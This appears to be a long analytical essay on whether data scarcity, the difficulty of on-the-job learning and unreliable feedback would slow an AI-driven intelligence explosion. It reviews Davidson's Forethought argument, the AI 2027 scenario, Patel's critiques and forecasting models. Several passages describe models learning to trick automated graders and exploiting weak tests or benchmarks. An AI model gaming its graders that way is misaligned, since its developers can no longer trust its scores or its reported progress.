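In Forethought's account, the second phase begins at "AI-human parity", when a company's AI systems, with no human researchers, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would with no AI developed after 2020. At that point, people and AI together might supply the equivalent of ten times the human research labour, because people could leave the execution to AI and concentrate on priorities. Davidson assumes that labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing power for the other half. Ten times the labour would then make software progress about three times as fast (10^0.5), and overall AI progress perhaps twice as fast. Davidson calls these numbers very rough. For comparison, Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that coding models were producing a speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months before.

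Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to fall short in this phase. Better software, by definition, gets the same abilities from less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. A company with roughly constant hardware could not train on ever-larger datasets anyway.

A related problem could still prevent the explosion. Some improvements to algorithms work best in larger training runs, so software progress might be only half as fast if the runs stopped growing. Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without extra hardware only if r is above 1, so if r were 1.5, halving it would end the acceleration. Davidson says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing power rather than data. The classification is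 reasonable, but it makes the essay's claim narrower than its title might suggest. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives reasons to doubt that computing power would be decisive.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson expects the first AI systems that reach parity to have very uneven abilities. They would work faster than human researchers, in far greater numbers and with much wider knowledge, but would still need much more data to learn something new.

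This weakness is hardly noticeable when AI systems work with familiar techniques. A model understands the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. No such literature exists for a technique that an AI system invented last week. A model might therefore match people on existing methods but fall behind them on ones it has just invented. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax, and points out that discovering an idea does not bring full understanding of it. Physicists today, for example, understand general relativity much better than Einstein did in 1917.

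Davidson thinks that adding an AI system's paper about its invention to the next model's training data would help only a little at first. A model that needs millions of examples will not learn much from a handful of papers, so AI systems would have to generate a large and varied body of work that uses the new technique. This takes computing power, and text written by AI is often less useful for training than text written by people. Companies could avoid this work by skipping promising techniques that are too unfamiliar, but that would slow progress too.

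Davidson gives two reasons why the tax would not stop progress from accelerating. The first, in the essay's summary, is that every new paradigm starts without a literature, so each step is harder by about the same amount. The second, in the body, is that companies can eliminate the tax by developing learning methods good enough to master a new technique from a few papers.

The first reason may not hold, because the handicap might grow. An early invention would have a lot in common with methods people have described at length, but the tenth might build on nine others that no person had written about. But AI systems would meanwhile be producing their own literature, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The second reason is better, but it holds only if learning methods improve soon enough.

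A reader's comment under the newsletter version of Forethought's essay questions this, suggesting that an explosion may be difficult or impossible to start before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and there are few examples of good judgement about a new method. If that is right, companies would already need an efficient learner to start the explosion that is supposed to produce one.

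Davidson partly anticipates this objection in a footnote. At parity, people would in practice keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists. AI systems working alone would have to make up for poor judgement with constant checking and very long thinking, which would be a "major drag" but might not cancel their advantages in speed and numbers. This account is plausible for the beginning of an explosion but less convincing for later stages, when people may no longer understand the methods well enough to judge them.

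### The human-quality ceiling

Developers can improve training data by filtering out poor pages and paying experts for demonstrations, but both methods collect what people already know. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily derive from human expertise and from things people have made. Worked solutions from a capable undergraduate are below this ceiling, and those from a superintelligence would be above it.

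To get past the ceiling, AI systems would have to produce better data than any they had learned from. One method is iterated distillation and amplification. Suppose a model can design a mediocre experiment in a minute and an excellent one in a day. The company has it spend a day on each of many designs, then trains the next model to produce designs of that quality in a minute. Given a day per design, the new model produces still better ones, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle uses computing power that the company would not need if it could record an expert doing the work.

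Davidson is confident that this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build RL environments around tasks they could not do themselves. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by Forethought in November 2026, provides further evidence. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably gained from longer thinking only up to the amounts used in their training. Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, so a company can get better work from them than they produced in training. But Tillman adds that this is probably easier in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. The finding is therefore more encouraging for the parts of AI research with measurable results than for research taste.

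The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate. Forecasts of an explosion, including Davidson's own, extrapolate past trends in software efficiency, and a large part of those gains may have come from better data. If data becomes harder to improve above the ceiling, the forecasts overestimate the speed of progress. But data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, which Davidson considers plausible, the slowdown must be small.

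If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past trends already include some of the slowdown, and progress could even speed up once AI systems pass that ceiling. Davidson leans towards a sudden jump in difficulty, because constructing data from scratch is different from extracting it from experts.

### Proportional and fixed delays

Davidson would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the ceiling together made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the essay's example, without these delays, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the two periods become six months and one and a half months. Progress is slower at every level of ability, but it still accelerates. The factor-of-two limit is Davidson's judgement, not the result of a model.

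The conclusion depends on the example's assumption that every step lengthens by the same proportion. Each step might instead need an extra, fixed three months of real-world testing. The table below compares the two kinds of delay, using invented numbers for a series of equal steps in ability. Without any delay, each step would take half as long as the one before.

| | No delay (months) | Each step half as long again (months) | Three months added to each step (months) |
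|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Step 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Step 8 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.09 |
| Steps 1 to 4 together | 22.5 | 33.75 | 34.5 |
| Steps 1 to 8 together | 23.9 | 35.9 | 47.9 |

Over the first four steps, the two kinds of delay add almost the same amount of time, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart. With a proportional delay, each later step still takes half as long as the one before, and in theory any number of steps would fit into 36 months. With a fixed delay, step lengths level off towards three months, so there can never be more than four steps a year. By the eighth step, the fixed delay has also doubled the total time, and Davidson would be surprised by more than a doubling.

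Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When part of a process speeds up, the rest comes to determine the total time. Amodei mentioned the law to Patel as a reason companies must remove every obstacle to automating AI research, not just most of them. Economists have made the same point about research in general. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automating most of the tasks of producing ideas has very different effects from automating all of them.

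The two delays Davidson describes are probably closer to proportional. AI systems can overcome the paradigm tax by generating text, and the human-quality ceiling by thinking longer. Both take computation, and better software gets more done with the same amount. Training runs are a harder case. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months, but find that there may be ways around this. For example, a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run.

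Better software would not shorten a three-month test in a hospital or a factory. But AI research needs few such tests, since a researcher can find out inside the data centre whether a new training method lets a model learn from less data. The delay would matter if researchers needed outside tests to tell whether models were getting better at anything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks they would. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's view, an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its higher scores would not carry over to the outside world.

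Even if Reed is right, a company would not have to test every step. If it ran one three-month test for every four steps, the delay would average about three weeks per step. A fixed delay would prevent the runaway acceleration in Davidson's argument, but AI could still improve quickly. In the invented example, progress that once took a year would eventually take just over three months, even with a test at every step.

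### Whether learning algorithms transfer

At the end of the explosion, a company would have AI systems that were superb at AI research but knew little about most other jobs. Davidson expects them to learn at least as efficiently as people by then, whether through better training algorithms, better in-context learning, data they generate themselves or some new paradigm. They would still need data about each job, which Forethought thinks companies could record within months. Davidson guesses that AI in competitive industries would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

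This requires a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on real ones. Davidson distinguishes the algorithm from the networks it trains. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, audio and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't treat patients but could have become a doctor with the same brain. The fact that trained networks generalise poorly is therefore weak evidence that learning algorithms won't transfer.

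The distinction is sound, but some examples support it better than others. Chess and Go have known rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate them perfectly, so AlphaZero did not have to transfer to a very different problem. The Transformer is a better example, because a robot's sensor readings have little in common with text. However, it shows only that one design can learn from many kinds of data when there is plenty of it.

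Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that can learn new kinds of work from very little data. A learner can manage with few examples if it starts with the right expectations about what it will find, but expectations that suit programming may not suit nursing. Amodei told Patel that people are born with brains that evolution has already shaped, whereas a language model starts from random weights. The ability to learn from little data might therefore transfer to new kinds of work less well than the ability to learn at all.

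Silver and Sutton's paper on the "era of experience" contains some evidence against Davidson. RL agents of the previous decade mastered many simulated games but not real-world problems, which are open-ended and have rewards that are hard to define. Davidson could reply that this is again a fact about particular trained agents. RL as a method has spread from games to mathematics and programming, where it now trains language models. But those models had already learned from trillions of words of human text, so RL did not spread to these fields without outside data.

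Both sides can use human evolution as an example. Davidson emphasises that natural selection made people better at hunting on the savannah and did nothing to prepare them for algebra, yet human learning turned out to work for algebra and every modern job. But evolution tested each human brain in the real world, through hunger, injury and other people. Human learning therefore transferred from the real world to abstract problems, while Davidson's argument depends on the reverse.

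Davidson replies that AI companies have a large advantage over evolution, because they can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test how well it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or a government computer system. They would keep the algorithms that did well and repeat the process, with a few real-world tasks among the tests. An algorithm that coped with such different digital tasks would probably cope with real work too. Companies would also know a lot about real jobs from the internet, paid experts and existing customers, and could design virtual tasks to resemble them.

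Sceptics doubt that AI systems could build those virtual tasks well enough. Transformer reports their argument that current models do not understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and will not until they have such data. The coffee shop would have the same difficulty simulating its customers. Unrealistic simulations are a more serious problem for teaching a particular job than for testing a learning algorithm. A model trained in a simulated hospital with the wrong death rates would learn bad medicine, but the simulation could still test whether an algorithm can work out an unfamiliar hospital's rules from a few weeks of records.

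Davidson's testing plan has a different weakness. *World of Warcraft* and accounting software are different tasks, but a computer can run both quickly and record everything that happens. An algorithm that relied on this speed and these complete records could pass every digital test and still fail in a workplace. Only the few real-world tasks in the plan would reveal this. Some of them could be short. A company could find out in a week whether a robot had learned to pack boxes from an hour of demonstrations. Finding out whether an AI had learned to manage a building project would take much longer, because mistakes in a schedule may not show until the builders reach them.

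## How forecasting scenarios use online learning

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows much the same sequence as Davidson's argument and adds dates. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research first and gets efficient learners later. The scenario describes one possible future in detail, and it moves faster than most of its authors expected. By publication, the median date that Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

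### Where OpenBrain gets its data

Agent-1, OpenBrain's model at the end of 2025, is first trained on about an internet's worth of text. The company then updates it often by training it on additional data or partly retraining it to fix weaknesses.

Agent-2, which receives new weights every day from January 2027, has three further sources of data. OpenBrain generates large amounts of synthetic data and filters it for quality. It spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. It also runs RL almost continuously on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing synthetic data, while two others update the weights.

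Agent-3 arrives that month and learns largely from its own longer reasoning, through the cycle of amplification and distillation that Davidson also relies on. In the amplification step, it can think for longer, use tools and consult other copies of itself. Earlier versions of this method worked for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, the method spreads to many other tasks because the models have become good enough to judge subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work. The scenario describes this extension in a single sentence, although much of the later progress depends on it.

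Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets even more online training. Large groups of copies practise long tasks together, mostly in simulations but partly on real AI research.

Only the web text and the paid recordings clearly come from outside the company. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 in-house, so those models can learn very little from customers. In July 2027 it releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, which is already better than a typical OpenBrain employee and takes on a wide range of remote work. Patel thinks a model would have to learn such jobs by doing them, but in the scenario most of the learning happens before any customer uses the model.

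#### The shortage of research taste

OpenBrain does run short of data for training research taste. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste matches only the 25th percentile of the company's scientists. AI 2027 explains that taste is hard to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data. The shortage limits algorithmic progress, which in March is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, even though OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 amount to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

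OpenBrain responds by having its automated coders build new training environments. A thousand copies get a few hundred processors, an internet connection and some research challenges, and they receive higher scores for more impressive results. In June, research would still slow by half if the human researchers left. By August, the AI systems outperform people at every part of AI research.

The shortage therefore lasts about five months after coding is automated, which seems short. A judge can score how impressive a result looks as soon as the work is done, but it may take much longer to learn whether a line of research was worth starting. The critical essay *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues more broadly that the scenario fails to account for how little suitable long-form training data exists. That is a little harsh, because OpenBrain spends billions on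 recordings of long tasks to try to solve this problem. But the essay is right that the timetable depends on the attempt working almost immediately.

### Kokotajlo's exchange with Patel

Kokotajlo defended the timetable in a comment under Patel's June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He thought their only serious disagreement was about when AI would learn flexibly on the job. Patel gave even odds of this by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Patel's other milestone was AI that could do a small business's taxes by 2028. Kokotajlo considered this roughly equivalent to the scenario's "superhuman coder", which he expected in early 2028.

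Kokotajlo's reason was that superhuman coders would speed up work on algorithms, and fully automated research would speed it up again. An invention that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 at the normal pace of research would then arrive later in the same year that superhuman coders did.

The speed-up this requires is modest by the standards of *AI 2027*. If researchers at today's pace would need four years, from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032, they would have to work about five times as fast to finish in ten months. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is already four times as fast as normal in March 2027 and ten times as fast by June. The argument works only if research on learning speeds up as much as other AI research, which would not happen if every test of a new method meant leaving an AI in a job for six months.

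Kokotajlo also summarised the gradual route to online learning that *AI 2027* depicts. Each week, and later each day, the company adds another round of fine-tuning (extra training on top of a finished model), with a growing share of the data coming from real work. In his summary, this arrangement is "janky" in early 2027 and gives way to something more elegant by the middle of the year.

This summary gives outside data a larger role than the scenario's own description of Agent-2 does. It also resembles the early version of learning on the job that Patel imagined a year later. But Patel expects models to improve mainly through this kind of use, whereas in the scenario it is only a stopgap until automated researchers invent something better.

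Another reader asked whether code and synthetic data could ever produce a self-driving construction truck, since so little real data exists about that work. Kokotajlo's argument is about how soon someone invents a better learning algorithm. It doesn't settle the reader's question, because the truck would still need some experience of building sites after that.

### Automated research first or efficient learning first

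Patel's 2025 argument and *AI 2027* differ on whether efficient learning from experience comes before or after automated AI research. Patel argued that AI had to learn efficiently before it could do most skilled jobs, including AI research. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research in August, then becomes better than the best people at every cognitive task in December. Efficient learning is one of the results of that automation. Alexander wrote in an online discussion that "data efficiency comes later, downstream of the intelligence explosion".

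One of the authors explained in a discussion on another forum that the story's AI systems begin 2027 about as data-efficient as those of 2025 and surpass people by the end of the year. The authors wanted to give a figure for data efficiency along the way but could not agree on a good definition, so they used compute efficiency instead. Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. The scenario therefore has no figure for data efficiency, the quantity in dispute. A reader who asked about this said he would probably bet against inefficient learners designing efficient ones.

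Forethought assumes the same order as *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt also expects AI research to be automated before AI can learn on the job from as little data as the best people need.

#### The charge of circularity

Critics say that this order is circular, because the automated researchers lack the ability they are supposed to invent. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Patel suggested that a million copies of a researcher who cannot learn would not be much better than one.

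Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, compares how fast humans and AI learn, using AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar first copied recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional practises for 23 years, which means the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. Online learning does not solve this problem, because a program that updates itself after every game will still fall behind its opponents if it needs thousands of games to detect a new strategy. AI research also changes constantly, so Bouchard concludes that a slow learner cannot do it, including the research that would make it learn faster.

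Part of Bouchard's evidence no longer holds. The essay claims that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, but AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The essay's argument about learning speed does not depend on that claim.

Researchers can invent an ability they lack, so the order of events in *AI 2027* is not strictly circular. The people who built AlphaZero, for example, could not play Go nearly as well as it did. The order fails only if inventing an efficient learner itself takes efficient learning, and OpenBrain has two substitutes for efficient learning. Its human researchers keep supplying judgement until the middle of 2027. It also has an enormous amount of experience to learn from, because it runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June and uses a quarter of its computing power for experiments. Human researchers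 who propose an idea often hear that the AI systems tested it three weeks earlier.

These substitutes work well when experiments need little compute and give clear results, but less well when a single experiment takes up a whole data centre or nobody can tell for months whether it succeeded. An inefficient learner could make a lot of progress by trying thousands of small changes to a training method, but it might struggle to recognise that an entirely new approach is worth pursuing if the first results look poor.

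### A Bright Winter

Progress could also stop before AI systems reach this stage. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run out of high-quality internet text, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective.

By mid-2026 the companies in "Plateau" use most of their AI chips for trial-and-error training with automated graders, and coding agents write many of the graders. Models improve a lot at narrow tasks. But every field needs its own grader, the skills don't carry over well, and models often learn to trick the grader instead of doing the task. AI-written graders are especially easy to trick. Progress flattens by late 2026, and everyone talks about data efficiency, but no one finds a way to achieve it.

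A company called FrontierAI then gambles on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the new agent is only modestly more reliable. AI shares crash, but existing tools get cheaper and better adapted to particular users, and by 2029 most people regard AI as an ordinary, useful technology. In the other ending the same gamble succeeds, so even in this scenario the data limit is not certain to hold.

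OpenBrain and the companies in "Plateau" use very similar methods. Both have AI systems write the practice tasks and grade the results. Their outcomes differ because *AI 2027* assumes that AI graders become reliable outside mathematics and code, and CFG assumes that they don't. How often a company updates the weights matters much less, because daily updates based on a bad grader would only teach a model to fool the grader sooner.

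Data is only one cause of the plateau in "A Bright Winter"; a trade war and nervous investors also cut off funding for larger training runs. So far, the scenario's dates look wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that nearly all had been too slow. Pre-training, RL, longer thinking and better software for agents had all kept producing gains. This is strong evidence against a plateau in 2026, but weaker evidence against one that begins when companies try to train skills that are harder to grade.

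### Data in quantitative models

*AI 2027* bases its dates partly on calculations. For each step between two milestones, it estimates how long the step would take with only humans working on the software, then shortens that time by its estimate of how much AI would speed up the work. The method does not treat data collection separately.

Collecting real-world data can greatly reduce the overall speed-up if AI cannot make it faster. Suppose a step would take people 60 months, including six months of recording real-world work. If AI made everything 25 times faster, the step would take 2.4 months. But if the recordings still took six months, the other 54 months of work would shrink to about 2.2, and the step would take about 8.2 months, an overall speed-up of about seven. The forecasting method allows for such a delay, because its definition of the speed-up covers everything that research involves,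 including the time that experiments take. But forecasters have to remember to include the delay, because the method does not add it automatically.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model by the organisation behind the scenario, replaces these separate estimates with one simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute:

E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

Here C is computing power and S is software efficiency relative to present-day training methods. If a company triples both its computing power and its software efficiency, E rises ninefold. The share of tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of E. Automation adds research labour, which improves the software and raises E further.

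Data affects S, though it is not a separate input here either. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, research on data is the foundation of algorithmic progress. If better data supplied half of the threefold software gain on a logarithmic scale, the gain without it would be the square root of 3, or about 1.7. Effective compute would then rise only about fivefold, and a forecaster who extended the old trend would miss the slowdown.

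The curve also places tasks with scarce data further along, on the assumption that enough effective compute will always reach them. Patel and other sceptics would reject that assumption. It may be reasonable for AI research, where a company can generate data by running more experiments, but it makes little sense for the coffee shop, because buying more processors won't show how customers respond to a new price.

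The authors choose the level of E at which AI can automate coding from evidence about actual models. At first they used the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers. For the speed-up, they extrapolate the part above 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, for example, the next doubling of that part brings them to 2 times and the one after that to 3. These measurements reflect any data shortage that has already slowed coding, but they cannot reveal one that will appear only when AI systems have to learn research taste.

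*GATE* (2025), an economic model on the website of the research institute Epoch AI, also has no part for data. One part models AI development, a second converts effective compute into automation, and a third converts automation into economic output. Epoch discusses data separately in a written forecast, *AI 2030*, which concludes that finding enough for the largest training runs may be hard, but that synthetic data and data other than text should make it possible. So the models leave data out mostly because forecasters have already judged that it will not be decisive, and the models' results can't be used as independent evidence for that judgement.

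### The scenario and the evidence of late 2026

Much of what OpenBrain does to train Agent-2 is now common practice. Nearly half of the training corpus for four of the *K2-Horizon* models is synthetic, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and they use RL to train models on a wide range of tasks. Agent-2's daily updates are less common in practice. The K2 Team's post-training ended after 13 days, and the weights of Claude Opus 5 stay fixed while people use it. The maker of Cursor updates a model from live use as often as every five hours, but only for programming.

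A company might be training an internal model every day without announcing it, as OpenBrain does. The public statements don't show whether any company is doing this. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major obstacle.

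The AI Futures Project's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, its AI Futures Model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of AI 2027's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

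A much larger change came on November 10. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this speedup below 4 percent.

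In the update, every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The acceleration is evidence against the strongest form of the circularity objection, because today's models are speeding up AI research even though they still learn inefficiently. But the new dates depend heavily on this one estimate of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up factor between 1.3 and 3, and if AI accounts for the same share throughout, its contribution could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.4.

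The estimate of AI's research taste is also less certain than the update might suggest, because Lifland and colleagues inferred it from the estimated acceleration in progress, and no one has measured it directly. They kept only the runs of their model that matched that acceleration. In the median run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which would put it ahead of Agent-2.

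The forecast about white-collar work also requires AI to handle clients and organisations it has never seen, whereas AI researchers can practise on their own company's experiments. To replace accountants, lawyers and managers before 2028, the new systems would have to either learn each job from very little data or have already learned enough from simulated work.

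## What feedback inside a data centre can and cannot check

A model can learn an accountant's job from simulated work only if the score for each practice task separates good accounting from bad. Otherwise, reinforcement learning also reinforces mistakes that score well. Without outside data, developers can still generate millions of practice tasks, but scoring them correctly is harder.

### Seven sources of feedback

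Developers have seven main ways to score a model's work entirely within the data centre. The table lists them roughly from most to least reliable, although a carefully written rubric can be more reliable than a few poor tests.

| Source | What a good score establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The theorem follows from the axioms | The formal statement may differ from what people meant |
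| Compiler and tests | The program obeys the language's rules and gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | The tests may miss faults or expect the wrong output |
| Game with exact rules | The player beat this opponent | Other opponents may play differently |
| Machine-learning experiment | This training method gave this result on this test | The result may be luck, or may disappear in a larger run |
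| Simulator | The action works in the simulator's version of the world | That version may be wrong or incomplete |
| Simulated user | A model playing a customer responded well | Real customers may respond differently |
| Model grading against a rubric | A model judged that the work meets a list of criteria | The judge may be wrong, or the list may omit what matters |

Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The remaining risk is that someone writes the wrong statement to prove. If they mean to prove that an equation has a positive solution but forget to write "positive", Lean may accept x = 0 as the solution, which correctly proves the wrong claim. Anthropic had to rule out this kind of error when its Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same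 statement as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

Software tests leave more room for error because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use 2 and 5, then 3 and 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both. Tests also miss qualities that matter to a program's maintainers, such as how readable the code is. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults.

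Simulators and simulated users rank lower because they are guesses about the world. A materials simulator may predict that an alloy is strong, but the real alloy may crack because of an impurity that the simulator leaves out. A simulated customer is a language model instructed to act as a customer. Its answers are based on text about customers in general, and it spends no money when it says it would buy something.

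A rubric for a legal memo might give points for naming the right precedent and stating the filing deadline, but a memo could earn every point and still recommend a hopeless strategy. Developers can reduce this risk by combining a weak source of feedback with a stronger one. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes replica websites on which AI agents practise. After each attempt, a program lists every change in the site's database, and a language model judges whether those changes match the task. The list shows whether the agent booked a meeting, for example, so the model has fewer chances to be wrong than if it had to work this out from screenshots.

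### What proof checkers have made possible

Silver and Sutton give AlphaProof as an example of a system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million of its own. Its developers, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that it also needed a large supply of problems written by humans.

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. For the trial-and-error stage, a language model translated about a million human-written problems into about 80 million formal statements in Lean, usually with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from the results. This stage took about 80,000 chip-days,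 equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof of it just as reliably. If the developers had relied on an answer key, each mistranslated problem would have been paired with the wrong answer. AlphaProof could therefore go beyond the answers people had written, but it still depended on people for the problems.

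AlphaProof also keeps learning during use. When it meets a hard problem, it generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and adjusts its weights by trying to solve them. This is online learning without new outside data. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of this training. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, it solved 43.7 percent with 12 chip-hours of searching per problem. Training on variants raised this to 53.9 percent with 50 chip-days per problem, and to 58.3 percent with ten times as much compute.

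In September 2026, an OpenAI system working on a much larger scale solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

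The agents proved that, under the equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations stop describing real fluids in this situation. Lean can certify a claim about the equations, but only measurements can show how well the equations match water in a pipe.

### When the answer key is wrong

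Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, so developers often compare a model's final answer with an expert's. This method becomes less reliable as models catch up with the experts.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers wherever it could, because using a language model to compare formulas would have added another source of error. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and correcting these showed that the model's answers were right. It solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

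Chandra and colleagues could correct the scores afterwards. If the same problems had been used for training, RL would have made the right answers less likely, perhaps without anyone noticing. Errors in an answer key also do more damage as a model improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 problems in 100, and a model gets those 4 right but 30 others wrong. Errors in the key then account for 4 of the 34 disagreements, or about 12 percent. Once the model gets only 2 others wrong, they account for 4 of the 6, and a developer who trusts the key will mostly be correcting answers that were right. Experts can review the disagreements, but this uses the scarce human labour that automatic scoring was supposed to save.

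### AI research as a special case

AI research experiments already run in a data centre, so they don't need a simulated workplace. To test a new training method, an automated researcher can train two small models, one with the method and one without, and measure which better predicts text that neither has seen.

A test result can still be wrong by chance. Suppose an automated researcher tries 1,000 useless changes, and each has a 1 percent chance of looking like an improvement by luck. About 10 will look like improvements. If the researcher repeats the test on those 10, there is only about a 10 percent chance that any will pass again. Repeating the test requires only more computing power, whereas a medical researcher retesting 10 drugs would need to recruit more patients.

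Checking whether a method works at full scale is slower, because a full training run takes months. A company might try out ideas in runs that each use a thousandth of the compute, so 1,000 trials would use as much as one full run. But a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by testing several model sizes and extrapolating the trend.

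The choice of what to work on gets the slowest feedback, because a direction can look unpromising for years before it produces results. In the Navier–Stokes project, people made most of these choices. OpenAI's staff gave the agents a list of famous open problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed useful ideas between groups of agents. The Lean check at the end confirmed that the proof was correct, but the staff couldn't have used it on the first day to find out which problem the agents would solve.

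Research on learning algorithms may also need feedback from outside the data centre, since Reed doubts that a company can compare them without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's digital tests should at least be enough to reject bad algorithms early, though.

### Tasks that a computer can replay

A task can be easy to check but still hard to learn. In the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that a model must also be able to "grind" a task, attempting it many times from the same starting point. For example, a company can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of an unfinished program. If 10 of them succeed, the company can compare their actions with those of the 990 that failed and reinforce the ones that led to success.

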